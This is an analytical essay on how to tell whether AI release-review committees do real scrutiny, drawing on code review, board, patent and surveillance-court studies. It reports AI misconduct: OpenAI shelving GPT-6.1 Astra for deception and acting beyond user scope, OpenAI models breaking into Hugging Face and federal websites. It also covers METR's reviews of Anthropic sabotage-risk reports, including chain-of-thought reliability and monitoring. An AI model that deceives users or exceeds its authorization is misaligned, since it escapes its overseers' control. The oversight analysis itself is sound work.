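Software projects record reviewers' comments and the defects that developers fix after release, so researchers can check whether code approved without comment has more defects. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examined three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, toolkits for graphics and image analysis.

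Having a review at all made little difference in some of the releases. In Qt 5.0.0, every change had been reviewed in 90% of all components (directories of code) and in 87% of those with post-release defects (defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release). The researchers therefore examined how much reviewers had participated, using only the fully reviewed components. This left too little of VTK to analyze, so the results cover two Qt releases and one ITK release. The statistical models controlled for other known predictors of defects, including a component's size and its earlier defects.

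| Measure (share of a component's changes) | Significant in | Predicted defects in a typical component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved only by the change's own author | Qt 5.0.0 | Five once the share reaches 84% |
| Approved faster than 200 lines per hour | Qt 5.1.0 | One once the share reaches 10% |
| Approved with no comment from another team member | Qt 5.0.0, Qt 5.1.0, ITK 4.3.0 | At least two above 71% in both Qt releases |

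Lack of discussion was the only measure that mattered in all three releases. The researchers rightly ignored comments from automated testing tools when counting discussion. They also rounded every predicted fraction up, so "five" could mean anything above four. A later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), added the reviewers' expertise and found that it was also linked to quality.

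The link looks much weaker after a replication. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the Qt data, which McIntosh supplied, and applied the same method to five releases of Google's Chrome browser. The importance of the review measures changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other variables the analyst kept. Dropping all the review measures barely reduced how much the models explained. For Qt 5.0, the share of variation explained fell from 62% to 61%. Discussion length was one of the stronger predictors in Qt, but not in Chrome. After discussing the results with the replicators, McIntosh said he didn't believe that review measures could dominate traditional ones such as size.

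Krutauz and colleagues mapped how the variables depend on one another and found no direct path from review measures to later defects. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. This is compatible with an earlier observation by McIntosh's team that several of the Qt components with the least discussion existed only to keep old software working. The Qt developers' attention may have moved to newer features.

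So silence in code review is probably more a sign of neglected or troubled code than a cause of defects. That would still be useful to a release committee, since reviewers may ask nothing about a chapter because nobody wants to deal with it. But the studies don't support predicting that a release with few questions will go wrong. Code review also covers thousands of small changes, each approved separately, whereas a release file gets a single approval.

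### What company directors ask

Company boards are closer to release committees in form, because a small group hears one proposal, usually from the chief executive, and votes on it. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses minutes from 402 board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government holds a large stake. The minutes record what each person said and cover 2,459 issues, 1,422 of which ended in a decision.

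At the average company, the directors asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues. The rate ranged from 1% to 21% across companies. Directors made such requests on 26% of audit matters and on none of the 361 formal items, such as approving the minutes of earlier meetings. The count probably leaves out questions that the chief executive answered on the spot.

Open dissent was even rarer. On average, 3.3% of votes were not unanimous, and boards went wholly or partly against the chief executive in 2.5% of decisions. The 2011 abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but the tables show that this is the rate of divided votes. The journal version, *What do boards really do?* (2013), gives 2.5% for disagreement with the chief executive.

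These boards were less passive than the percentages suggest. In 63% of meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative of their own, or departed from the chief executive's proposal. They also often disagreed during the discussion and then voted with the majority. At one company, the directors wanted large cuts to the budget. The chief executive replied that he regarded their intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved his version. Anyone who saw only the vote would conclude that the directors had no objections, and counting questions can't detect this kind of failure either, in which directors object and then give way.

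The study also includes a good example of why the text of a question matters. Two boards had to approve similar early-retirement plans, and both asked what the plan would cost, so a tally of boards that asked about cost would rate them equally. One chief executive gave a single total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. The other gave a detailed breakdown, but his directors still wanted to know the criteria for choosing who could retire early and which professions the company would hire from to replace them. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, after they had the answers.

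One author, Schwartz-Ziv, coded all the minutes and checked her coding at least twice. This would catch slips, but it doesn't show that another reader would have coded them the same way. The minutes also leave out what directors and executives say to each other outside meetings. The directors in this study were government appointees paid a small, fixed fee per meeting, and the authors expect them to be less active than directors with money at stake.

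Audit matters are a fairer comparison for AI releases than the 8% rate, because a board's agenda is full of routine items and a frontier model release isn't routine. Even on those, the directors asked for nothing further about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that silence on a single serious item is quite normal.

### Where the counts mislead

Reviewers may ask their best questions before there is a formal submission. If a biologist on the committee sees a draft and asks about the refusals, the evaluators can rerun the test and put the new score in the final file. Nobody then needs to raise the matter again, so an effective review can leave the official comment log empty. Questions asked aloud in a meeting are also lost if the minutes record only that "the committee discussed the evaluation". A developer can prevent most of these losses with little effort by keeping comments on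 drafts and recording the wording of spoken questions. Anthropic's practice of passing internal feedback to the people who approve its risk reports would preserve some of them.

A clear file also attracts fewer questions than a confusing one. If it shows how refusals were treated and gives the score both ways, a careful reader has nothing to ask about the refusals. Rewarding reviewers for the number of questions they ask would therefore reward them for receiving bad submissions. To check whether a committee asked few questions because the file was clear or because it was inattentive, a company can have an outside expert read the same file and list the questions it leaves open. If the expert has ten serious questions and the committee had none, the clarity of the file is not a good explanation.

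Some reviewers send dozens of comments about commas, chart colors and the order of the appendices. These comments show that someone went through the document. They score well on pointing to a passage and on spread, and may greatly raise the density, but they are no evidence that the reviewer could judge the science. Coders can therefore also record whether any answer to a question could have affected the decision. The question about refusals passes this test because one possible answer puts the model over the threshold.

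A virologist might send only that question. Over 15,000 new words, that is 0.7 questions per 10,000 words, while a colleague who asks twenty generic questions scores 13, even though the virologist did the better review. Committee averages hide such a question, so an analyst should always quote the most consequential question next to the numbers. If a developer ships only a handful of major models a year, a director can read every question, and the counts are mostly useful for deciding where to look. These measures don't show whether the evaluators acted on a question.

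### Silence on easy and novel releases

An absence of questions is weaker evidence of a rubber stamp when reviewers had little to ask about. For example, a committee might review a minor update to a model it approved two months ago, with the same safeguards and almost the same test results. Perhaps 40% of careful reviews of such an update would produce no written questions, compared with 80% of rubber stamps. (These figures and the ones below are invented.) The likelihood ratio is then 2, so if one approval in twenty is a rubber stamp, the absence of questions raises the probability that this one is from 5% to about 10%.

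Suppose instead that the release is the same developer's first model to cross a threshold for biological risk, and that it relies on a safeguard nobody has used before. Careful reviewers would almost always have questions, so perhaps only 2% of substantive reviews would contain none. Rubber-stampers might also feel that they ought to say something, so the share of their reviews without questions falls to 60%. Silence is then 30 times as likely in a rubber-stamp review as in a substantive one, which raises the probability of a rubber stamp from 5% to about 61%. An empty comment log is therefore alarming for this model, even though it is almost meaningless for the update.

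The analyst has to decide how novel a release is before reading the reviewers' comments. Otherwise, they may call a release routine just because nobody asked about it. The analyst can base this decision on the share of new words in the file, whether the model crosses a threshold for the first time, and whether any safeguard lacks a track record.

The same comparison works within a single file. A committee might send fifteen good questions about the chapters on cyberattacks, which its members know well from earlier releases, and none about the new biological safeguard. The total would look adequate, and the spread might too, so the analyst would find the gap only by counting questions about the new sections separately.

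## Changes made because of the review

If a reviewer caused a change to the file, the safeguards or the model, that is better evidence of a substantive review than a question, because the reviewer must have noticed something and had enough influence to get it changed. But authors keep working on a file after they submit it, so some changes between submission and approval would have happened without any review. The analyst has to find out which ones the reviewers caused.

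### Matching comments to changes

The analyst starts with the submitted text, the approved text and every dated comment. Software can list the differences between the two texts. Changes to the model or its safeguards may not appear there, so the analyst must also compare the model versions, the filter settings and the rules on who gets access. For each comment, the analyst then looks for a difference that does what the reviewer asked. Two people should do this separately, because a comment like "please strengthen section 4" could match almost any edit.

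A match shows only that the change came after the comment. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) quotes a team manager at Microsoft who wanted to know whether a comment resulted in "a change that wouldn't have been there before".

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a comment, but the record can provide evidence of whether the comment caused a change. It didn't if a draft saved before the comment already contains the change, and it probably didn't if the change was already on the evaluators' to-do list. A thank-you from the submitter is weak evidence, since people thank reviewers out of politeness. The best evidence may come from passages that drew no comment. Suppose the evaluators corrected the scoring of refusals in the virology section, where a reviewer had asked about it, but left the same mistake in the chemistry section, where nobody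 had. The reviewer almost certainly caused the virology correction.

A developer can make this easier by having submitters include with the file a list of changes they already plan to make. The analyst then credits reviewers only with changes that aren't on the list.

A change log alone doesn't show that a review was substantive. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated one in its system card (a public safety report) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to an entry for June 25, the summary at the front had called alignment risk "low" while a later section called it "very low", so the company changed the summary. Although this edit changed a stated risk rating, it only brought the summary into line with the analysis. The entry also doesn't identify who noticed the mismatch, so an analyst couldn't attribute the correction to a reviewer.

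### From wording to a different model

In the invented virology test from the previous section, the evaluators scored 44 refusals as wrong answers. A reviewer's comment about those refusals could lead to changes of very different kinds:

| Level | Kind of change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wording | "Refused" becomes "declined to answer" |
| 2 | Added disclosure | The summary now gives the number of refusals |
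| 3 | New test or analysis | The evaluators repeat the test on a version trained not to refuse |
| 4 | Altered safeguards | The developer adds a filter for questions about failed virology experiments |
| 5 | Narrower access | Only vetted laboratories can use the model for biology |
| 6 | Different model | The developer retrains the model or ships another one |

The levels describe how far a change reaches from the text towards what people can do with the model, not how important it is. If the repeated test raises the score from 31% to 36%, above the developer's 35% threshold, that change matters more than a small adjustment to a filter. The analyst should also note the direction of each change, since reviewers sometimes persuade a developer to loosen a safeguard.

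Two shares summarize the result. The first is the number of comments that caused at least one change, divided by the number that asked for something. The second is the share of review-caused changes that made harm after release more or less likely or severe. Most changes that count towards the second share are at levels 4 to 6. Disclosures and tests change what the decision-maker knows, and they affect risk only if someone acts on them.

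Suppose reviewers send eighteen comments and twelve of them (67%) lead to changes. Those twelve produce twenty changes: thirteen to wording, four disclosures, two new tests and one stronger filter. Only the filter, 5% of the changes, altered risk. A developer that wants its review process to look good will quote the 67%. The share of submissions that changed, such as the 24.4% of applications reported by the US surveillance court, leaves out even more, because a submission with one reworded sentence could count as much as one with a new safeguard.

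A 5% share isn't necessarily bad. If the model was safe and its safeguards were adequate, careful reviewers would have had no reason to change them. Both new tests could also have turned out differently. They are stronger evidence of a substantive review if the reviewers wrote down before each test which result would change their decision.

A committee can request some changes without reading the file. It could tell every team to add the same paragraph about the limits of testing, and every team would comply. The check for generic questions also applies here. If the comment that led to a change would fit any other model's file, the change is weak evidence that anyone studied this one.

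### Useful comments at Microsoft

Bosu and colleagues studied about 1.5 million code review comments and measured something close to the share that led to a change. They first asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own code as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, and to explain each rating. The developers rated almost 69% at least somewhat useful. They valued comments that identified bugs or cases where the code would fail, but most comments were about something else. Over 60% of the "somewhat useful" ones were about documentation, layout, organization or a different way to solve the problem.

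The researchers noticed that after a useful comment, the author very often changed the code close to the line in question. They classified another 844 comments by hand and trained a program on all the rated comments. A change within one line of the comment was the strongest signal. Of the comments followed by such a change, 88% were useful, and 78% of useful comments were followed by one. The program also used a few other features, including whether someone had marked the comment "Won't Fix", and misclassified about 17% of comments in testing.

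In one study of code review at Microsoft, 65.5% of the comments were rated useful. The share varied little across the five products, from 63.3% for the Exchange email server to 68.6% for the Azure cloud software. Remarks about typos and indentation counted as useful, so these figures don't show how many comments made the software safer. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, another Microsoft study, by Bird and Bacchelli, also found that reviews are less about defects than people expected.

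Familiarity with the file was the best predictor of useful comments. Among reviewers who had never reviewed the file, 32 to 37% of comments were useful, compared with 65 to 71% among those who had. The share kept rising until a reviewer had seen the file about five times. New employees also made a larger share of useful comments as their first year went on. Changes that touched more files drew a smaller share of useful comments. Whether the reviewer was on the author's team made almost no difference.

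Part of the gap between new and experienced reviewers comes from how usefulness was defined. Newcomers ask questions to understand the code, and the developers rated them not useful because they didn't improve the code. In a release review, a newcomer's question could expose an assumption that everyone else has stopped noticing. Still, the gap is large enough to concern a committee that often changes members. OpenAI appoints its advisory group for one-year terms, so members who aren't reappointed may leave before they have seen the same kind of report five times.

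Of the comments that the author never replied to, 88% were useful, compared with 49% of those that got a reply. Authors often fixed simple problems without replying, while many of the replies answered questions or rejected false alarms. An analyst therefore can't judge what reviewers changed by the length of the discussion. The one-line rule won't work for release files either, because a comment about a test on page 40 may lead to a new filter that appears only in another team's records.

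### Corrections to a consent form

Research ethics boards decide whether studies on human subjects may go ahead, and they can require changes to the study itself or to the consent form, which explains it to participants. Suppose a board returns a drug trial with thirty required changes, and the researchers make them all. Twenty-seven simplify sentences in the consent form, two add side effects to it, and one lowers the starting dose. Every comment led to a change, but only one change in thirty reduced the physical risk to participants. (These figures are invented. To learn how often real boards work like this, someone would have to classify the changes in their letters.)

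The lower dose alone may justify the review. If the board had required thirty changes to wording and none to the dose, the record would look almost the same to someone who only counted changes, even though the board might never have considered the dose. The two side effects added to the consent form should count as disclosures, not wording, because a participant who learns that the drug has damaged people's livers may decide not to take part. Counting changes is just as misleading for an AI release when reviewers polish the public summary and ask nothing about the safeguards.

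### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) covers sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with two reviews, one by METR and one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR reviewed two more risk reports in 2026, and it described what changed between versions in enough detail to try out the tracing method. These reviews weren't release approvals, because the models were already in public use when METR finished and it had no power to withdraw them.

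METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the clearest case. The reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about Claude Opus 4, including one about its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. If training rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, this text becomes less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that pressure of this kind in training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The first answer is good evidence of what Anthropic would have believed if METR had not asked for details, so the reviewers almost certainly caused this change, which counts as a disclosure on the scale above.

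None of the revisions made the reviewed models safer. Anthropic (2025) describes its edits after August 20, when METR's official review began, as clarifying the existing situation "rather than introducing new safeguards". The company reports that it moved away from this kind of training pressure in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with both review teams led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes to training. The change to training may be the most important result of the exercise, but it is also the hardest to attribute to the review. Bowman and colleagues might have noticed the problem while drafting, and "supported" could mean that the change was already under way.

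The internal reviewers' influence is even harder to trace. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman said that the Stress-Testing team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many results. It disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The report went through several rounds of revision with both teams, and the published accounts don't show which team prompted which edits. Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

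The second review is better documented. Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advises readers to use the review of the original, which shows the first draft's weaknesses.

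METR also listed all nine issues that it removed after the revision, which were about the report's arguments and evidence. Two were significant, meaning they cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. In one, the reviewers objected that Anthropic's central argument considered only misalignment from reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training could also cause it. In the other, they wanted the company to specify, preferably in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Six issues were minor and mostly concerned gaps in the reasoning. The ninth concerned a missing test result and had already been settled in private correspondence. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. That would have changed a safeguard, but it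 was still only a recommendation in the updated review.

Some comments achieved their purpose without any edit. METR raised a significant issue with the information about whether training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic privately shared more results, including that its automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue to minor, although the public report still doesn't give readers the answer. A comparison of the two reports would miss this, so the analyst needs a separate category for comments that the submitter answered without changing the report.

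Anthropic also checked METR's review for confidential information before publication, and METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. METR reports that the removed information was not essential to any major conclusion. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and readers would not see a review it had blocked, so the published reviews are a selected sample.

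The third review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. It centered on a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic followed up with them. In March, METR believed that all five had then changed their answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects this, reporting that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted that person as a no. The reviewers found the error only because they pursued a point they had treated as minor two months earlier.

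METR removed this issue from its updated review, along with a complaint about a missing "modest", because it expected Anthropic to fix both. An analyst should check the later public version before counting either as a change. The main dispute stayed open. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the survey couldn't distinguish a tiny risk from nearly even odds. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

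| Review | Significant issues removed | Significant issues left | Minor issues removed | Minor issues left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 3 (net) | 3 | 8 (net) | 9 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

METR also added new issues between versions, so the 2025 figures are net and the true number of removals could be higher. In both 2026 reviews, more issues remained than Anthropic's revisions resolved. This suggests the reviewers were independent, since they didn't drop their objections when the company disagreed. It also means Anthropic could keep its conclusion while the reviewers considered part of the case for it inadequate. The series may not continue in this form. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not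 done so.

### Changes made before submission

The main objection to counting changes is that submitters fix in advance what they expect a strict committee to reject. The most effective committees may therefore prompt the fewest changes, and their records would then look the same as those of ineffective committees.

Earlier drafts can show whether the prospect of review changed a document before it was submitted. The analyst compares the first saved draft with the submitted file and looks for changes explained by reference to the reviewers, such as a note that "the committee will want the score without refusals". Notes from meetings before the review can also show this. Some METR staff gave informal feedback on early drafts of the 2025 sabotage report before the official review began, so the published issue counts leave out any changes that resulted from that feedback.

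Checklists written after an earlier rejection are better evidence, because they have dates. Suppose a committee rejects a file over how it treated the model's refusals, and a week later the evaluators add "report the score both ways" to their checklist. If every later file reports both scores from the start, and files from before the rejection didn't, the committee deserves credit for the change even though it no longer appears in the committee's records. METR's list of assumptions could have a similar effect, since METR had used a similar list with OpenAI and developers can now read the questions in advance. A company that expects to be asked whether it trained a model's reasoning to look harmless has a reason to avoid doing so.

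Outside critics can also influence the file for the next model rather than the current one. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1, called for new evaluations and noted that the company had introduced its latest relevant automated evaluation in May 2026. An analyst can use that date as a baseline to check whether the next model was tested with newer ones.

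When a reviewer repeats a complaint from an earlier review, that is evidence that the company didn't address likely objections before submitting its report. In 2025, METR thought that Anthropic underestimated how far a model's ability to recognize tests could distort the results, and in 2026 it raised much the same objection to the Opus 4.6 report. The 2025 report also listed an assumption about how other AI developers use Claude models. Anthropic left it out in 2026, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Anthropic may have disagreed or run out of time, but on these two points the earlier review didn't lead it to submit a report that satisfied METR.

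A committee that has never changed anything needs evidence to claim that submitters fear it. They most likely learned that fear from a refusal or a burdensome change, and the committee should be able to name the case. The example should still be checked against the drafts, because a submitter can stage a change by leaving out a safeguard it always meant to include, then adding it during review.

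## Conditions, rejections and what a high approval rate shows

A genuine refusal is the clearest sign that reviewers treat bad submissions differently from good ones. Refusals are easy to count, so outsiders often judge a committee by its approval rate. That rate can change by tens of percentage points depending on which cases the analyst includes. Even when the cases are counted correctly, a careful committee can have an approval rate near 100% if it receives only good submissions.

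### One patent office, several approval rates

Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how often the US Patent Office grants a patent, mainly because rejected applicants can refile. Refiling keeps the original application date and restarts the examination. If the second attempt succeeds, an analyst can count one failure and one success, or just one success.

The choice matters a great deal in the figures from *Patent Applications and the Performance of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Cotropia, Quillen and Webster, 2015). In the 2014 fiscal year, the office allowed 322,214 applications, and applicants abandoned 287,526, of which they refiled 192,399.

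| Cases counted | Calculation | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every allowance and every abandonment | 322,214 / 609,740 | 53% |
| Allowances, plus abandonments without refiling | 322,214 / 417,341 | 77% |
| All outcomes, minus every refiled application submitted that year | 322,214 / 349,475 | 92% |

The 92% figure is probably too high. It requires subtracting all 260,265 refiled applications, although only 192,399 abandoned applications were refiled. Many of the others must have followed successful applications, since an inventor with one patent can file again to seek a related one, and subtracting those removes failures that never happened. Ebert (2004) had already called earlier estimates by Quillen and Webster flawed. Those estimates put the rate at 85% or more, and possibly as high as 97%, when the usual figure was between 62% and 68%.

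Cotropia and colleagues also compare the American rate with those of Europe (about 49%) and Japan (about 53%), and suggest that the US office has become less selective. But the simplest way of counting puts the American rate for 2013 at about 53% too. The US office could therefore look far more lenient than Japan's or about the same, depending on how its approvals are counted.

Yearly totals are also unreliable because the applications abandoned in a given year were mostly filed in earlier years. A blog post by Written Description (2015) reports that its writer misread the Cotropia study and told a conference that the true abandonment rate was about 9%. A researcher in the audience, who had helped trace individual applications to their final outcomes, corrected the figure to one in the 30% range.

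That researcher co-wrote the tracing study by Carley, Hegde and Marco, *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?* They followed 2.15 million new applications filed from 1996 to 2005, 99.8% of which had reached an outcome by mid-2013, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds That Getting a Patent is Becoming More Difficult*. They found that 55.8% became patents without the use of continuations, a common form of refiling. The share that became patents this way fell from 70% for applications filed in 1996 to 40% for those filed in 2005. It was 42.8% for drugs and medical instruments and 66.6% for electrical inventions. Written Description, citing the same project, says about 60% of drug applications and over 80% of electrical ones "eventually issued". These figures are presumably higher because they include patents that came through a later, related application.

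NYU Stern notes that applicants' decisions to withdraw, as well as refusals, drove the rates. Some applicants give up for business reasons, so a low approval rate can overstate how often examiners held firm.

An approval rate also depends on which date is used to group the cases. In *The Real-Time View*, Crouch (2026) grouped patent applications by the month in which each case ended and got a rate of 75%. A month earlier he had grouped them by filing date, which works well for following one generation of applications but can't show current policy, because a case takes years to finish. Patently-O's *The Third Way* (2026) instead uses the date of the examiner's last substantive action, because that was when the office made its decision. If an AI developer's committee became stricter in September, grouping by decision date would show the change at once, while grouping by submission date might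 hide it until the following year.

### The same choices for an AI developer

Suppose a committee receives 13 models over three years. It approves nine on the first submission and defers four. The evaluators repair three of the deferred models, and the committee approves them on the second submission. The team behind the fourth withdraws it.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First submissions approved | 9 / 13 | 69% |
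| Approvals per round of review | 12 / 16 | 75% |
| Models eventually approved | 12 / 13 | 92% |
| Approvals among final decisions | 12 / 12 | 100% |

A critic could truthfully report that this committee has never rejected a model, and the company could reply, also truthfully, that the committee sent back almost a third of them. The rate for first submissions is the most useful of the four for judging whether the reviews were substantive, because later approvals don't dilute the deferrals. The analyst still has to check that nobody staged the deferrals. There is a similar gap in Utah, where judges approved search warrant applications in 89% of reviews but eventually approved 98% of the applications.

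A withdrawal is effectively a rejection if the team gave up after a reviewer objected, but the committee deserves no credit if the team dropped the model because a competitor had made it pointless. The analyst can usually tell which happened by checking whether a written objection came before the withdrawal.

Now suppose the same company also shipped five updates that it considered too minor to review. None of the four rates would count them. An analyst should therefore also report coverage, the share of shipped releases that went through review. Here it is 12 of 17, or 71%. Calculating coverage requires a list of everything the company shipped, compiled from product announcements or deployment logs rather than the committee's files. The list should also name whoever decided that each update was minor. If that person led the product team, the committee reviewed only what the team chose to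 send it.

### Conditions before launch and promises for later

Many approvals come with conditions, and a committee that attaches them to every release can look strict even if it never delays one. If a condition must be met before launch, the company can't ship until someone confirms that it has, for example, fixed a filter. Other conditions let the company ship now and do the work later, such as running another evaluation within 60 days. By then customers depend on the model, the evaluators are working on the next one, and the committee's only real sanction is to withdraw a product that is already earning money.

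An analyst can record five things for each condition: its wording, its due date, the consequence of missing it, who confirmed that the company had met it, and when. Suppose a committee attaches ten conditions to a release. Three bind before launch, and the company meets them all. Six months later, it has kept two of the seven promises on time and one late, and has let the other four lapse without any consequence. The company can advertise an approval with ten conditions, but four of them changed nothing. (Promises that haven't fallen due yet belong in neither column.)

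The committee deserves no credit for a condition that the developer was already going to meet. A condition such as "continue to monitor for misuse" shouldn't count either, because it is too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer has met it.

Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the US court that approves secret surveillance, told the Senate that its judges sometimes shorten the period an agency asked for or order it to report back. The court keeps its lawyers' written analysis and the judge's notes, so the judge considering a renewal sees any earlier problems. For an American target, the agency must seek renewal within 90 days to continue. An expiry date on an AI release approval would likewise let a committee refuse renewal if the developer had broken its promises.

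### Models that developers withheld or restricted

Outsiders learn about individual release decisions mostly from announcements and the press. The clearest public refusal is that of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release it. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also mentioned how it reported its work to the user. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company saw high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

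Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task becomes difficult), and GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on laziness. OpenAI therefore gave up a launch over particular defects in a model that had improved on another measure, which is good evidence that its decision depended on content. Those were defects of behavior, however, so we can infer little from them about whether reviewers would notice a badly designed test of biological knowledge.

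The circumstances also make it a weaker guide to ordinary reviews. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during the summer, and days before the announcement OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two federal agencies. Another incident caused by a new model would have been unusually damaging, so the same committee might have been more lenient in a quieter year.

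The case is also hard to classify in a table of outcomes, because Jain gave reasons for the decision but didn't describe the procedure. It could be a rejection by the advisory group, a decision by the chief executive, or a withdrawal before anyone submitted a file. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set a demanding standard or only stopped a model that any reviewer would have stopped.

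By contrast, Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of the earlier GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. This condition applies from the first day and affects what most users can do. An analyst who sorted releases into "approved" and "refused" would group GPT-6 Astra with models released without restrictions.

Approvers may have reason to reject more models in future. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted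 new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may hold models back even if doing so hurts the company.

This suggests that the share of bad submissions could be substantial, but doesn't prove it. People who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and two dozen worried employees could all be thinking of the same two or three models. Still, they know these models better than outsiders do. Mills also describes a debate over whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Such models would not appear in the release statistics, even if thousands of employees used them every day.

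### A court that approved 99.97% of requests

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may secretly monitor or search suspected spies, terrorists and other agents of foreign powers. Its judges normally hear only the government's side. Agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied eleven. Many critics concluded that the court was a rubber stamp. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argues that the approval rate alone is not evidence for that conclusion, because the government chooses which requests to make.

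His argument has two premises. The first is that requests burden the government, because they take up the time of scarce experts and a lawyer who makes weak arguments loses credibility with judges they will meet again. The second is that the rules are clear enough for the government to predict the result, since an agency that has filed 33,900 requests knows how the court will probably treat the next one. If both are true, agencies will hold back the requests they expect to lose, however strict the judges are.

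Clarke argues that the approval rate can be as high as 99.97%, even though some requests must be uncertain, because the court reveals its view in advance. Otherwise, a lawyer might reasonably file a request with an 80% chance of success, and enough of those would pull the rate well below 99.97%. According to Walton, the government usually sends a near-final draft at least a week ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff examines it, often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary opinion, which the staff pass on to the government. The government can then add facts, change the request, ask for a hearing or drop the request. The annual statistics include only final applications, so they leave out any request the government dropped after a discouraging phone call.

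Clarke then checked whether other one-sided proceedings have similar results:

| Type of request | Period | Requests | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance | 1979–2012 | 33,900 | 99.97% |
| Criminal wiretaps | 1968–2012 | 50,419 | 99.93% |
| Search warrants with delayed notice | Year to September 2008 | 763 | 99.6% |
| Extensions of the delay | Year to September 2008 | 528 | 99.8% |
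| Re-examination of a patent | 1981–2013 | 12,874 | 92% |

Clarke also cites restraining orders for domestic abuse in Connecticut, where judges approved 90%. The comparison undermines two popular explanations of the surveillance court's record. A former judge of the court attributed it to a low legal standard, but judges approve criminal wiretaps almost as often, and Clarke argues that the higher legal standard for wiretaps should have produced a different rate. Others blamed the fact that Republican presidents had appointed most of the court's judges, but the judges who handle the other warrants are politically far more mixed.

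The comparison can't show that any of these judges are careful, because they may all approve whatever the government sends them. Clarke calls this objection credible, but replies that critics should then attack one-sided proceedings in general rather than one court. His selection argument is also compatible with a careless court. If agencies knew that the judges would sign anything, they would file every request they wanted and get them all approved. We would therefore expect an approval rate near 100% from any predictable court, whether careful or careless.

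Small differences between such rates mean even less. Walton pointed out that judges refused only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012, and said the wiretap approval rate was higher than his own court's. Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, took this as a sign that the surveillance court was tougher. But over its full history, the surveillance court refused eleven of 33,900 applications, or 0.032%, slightly below the 0.037% for wiretaps, so the ranking depends on the years chosen.

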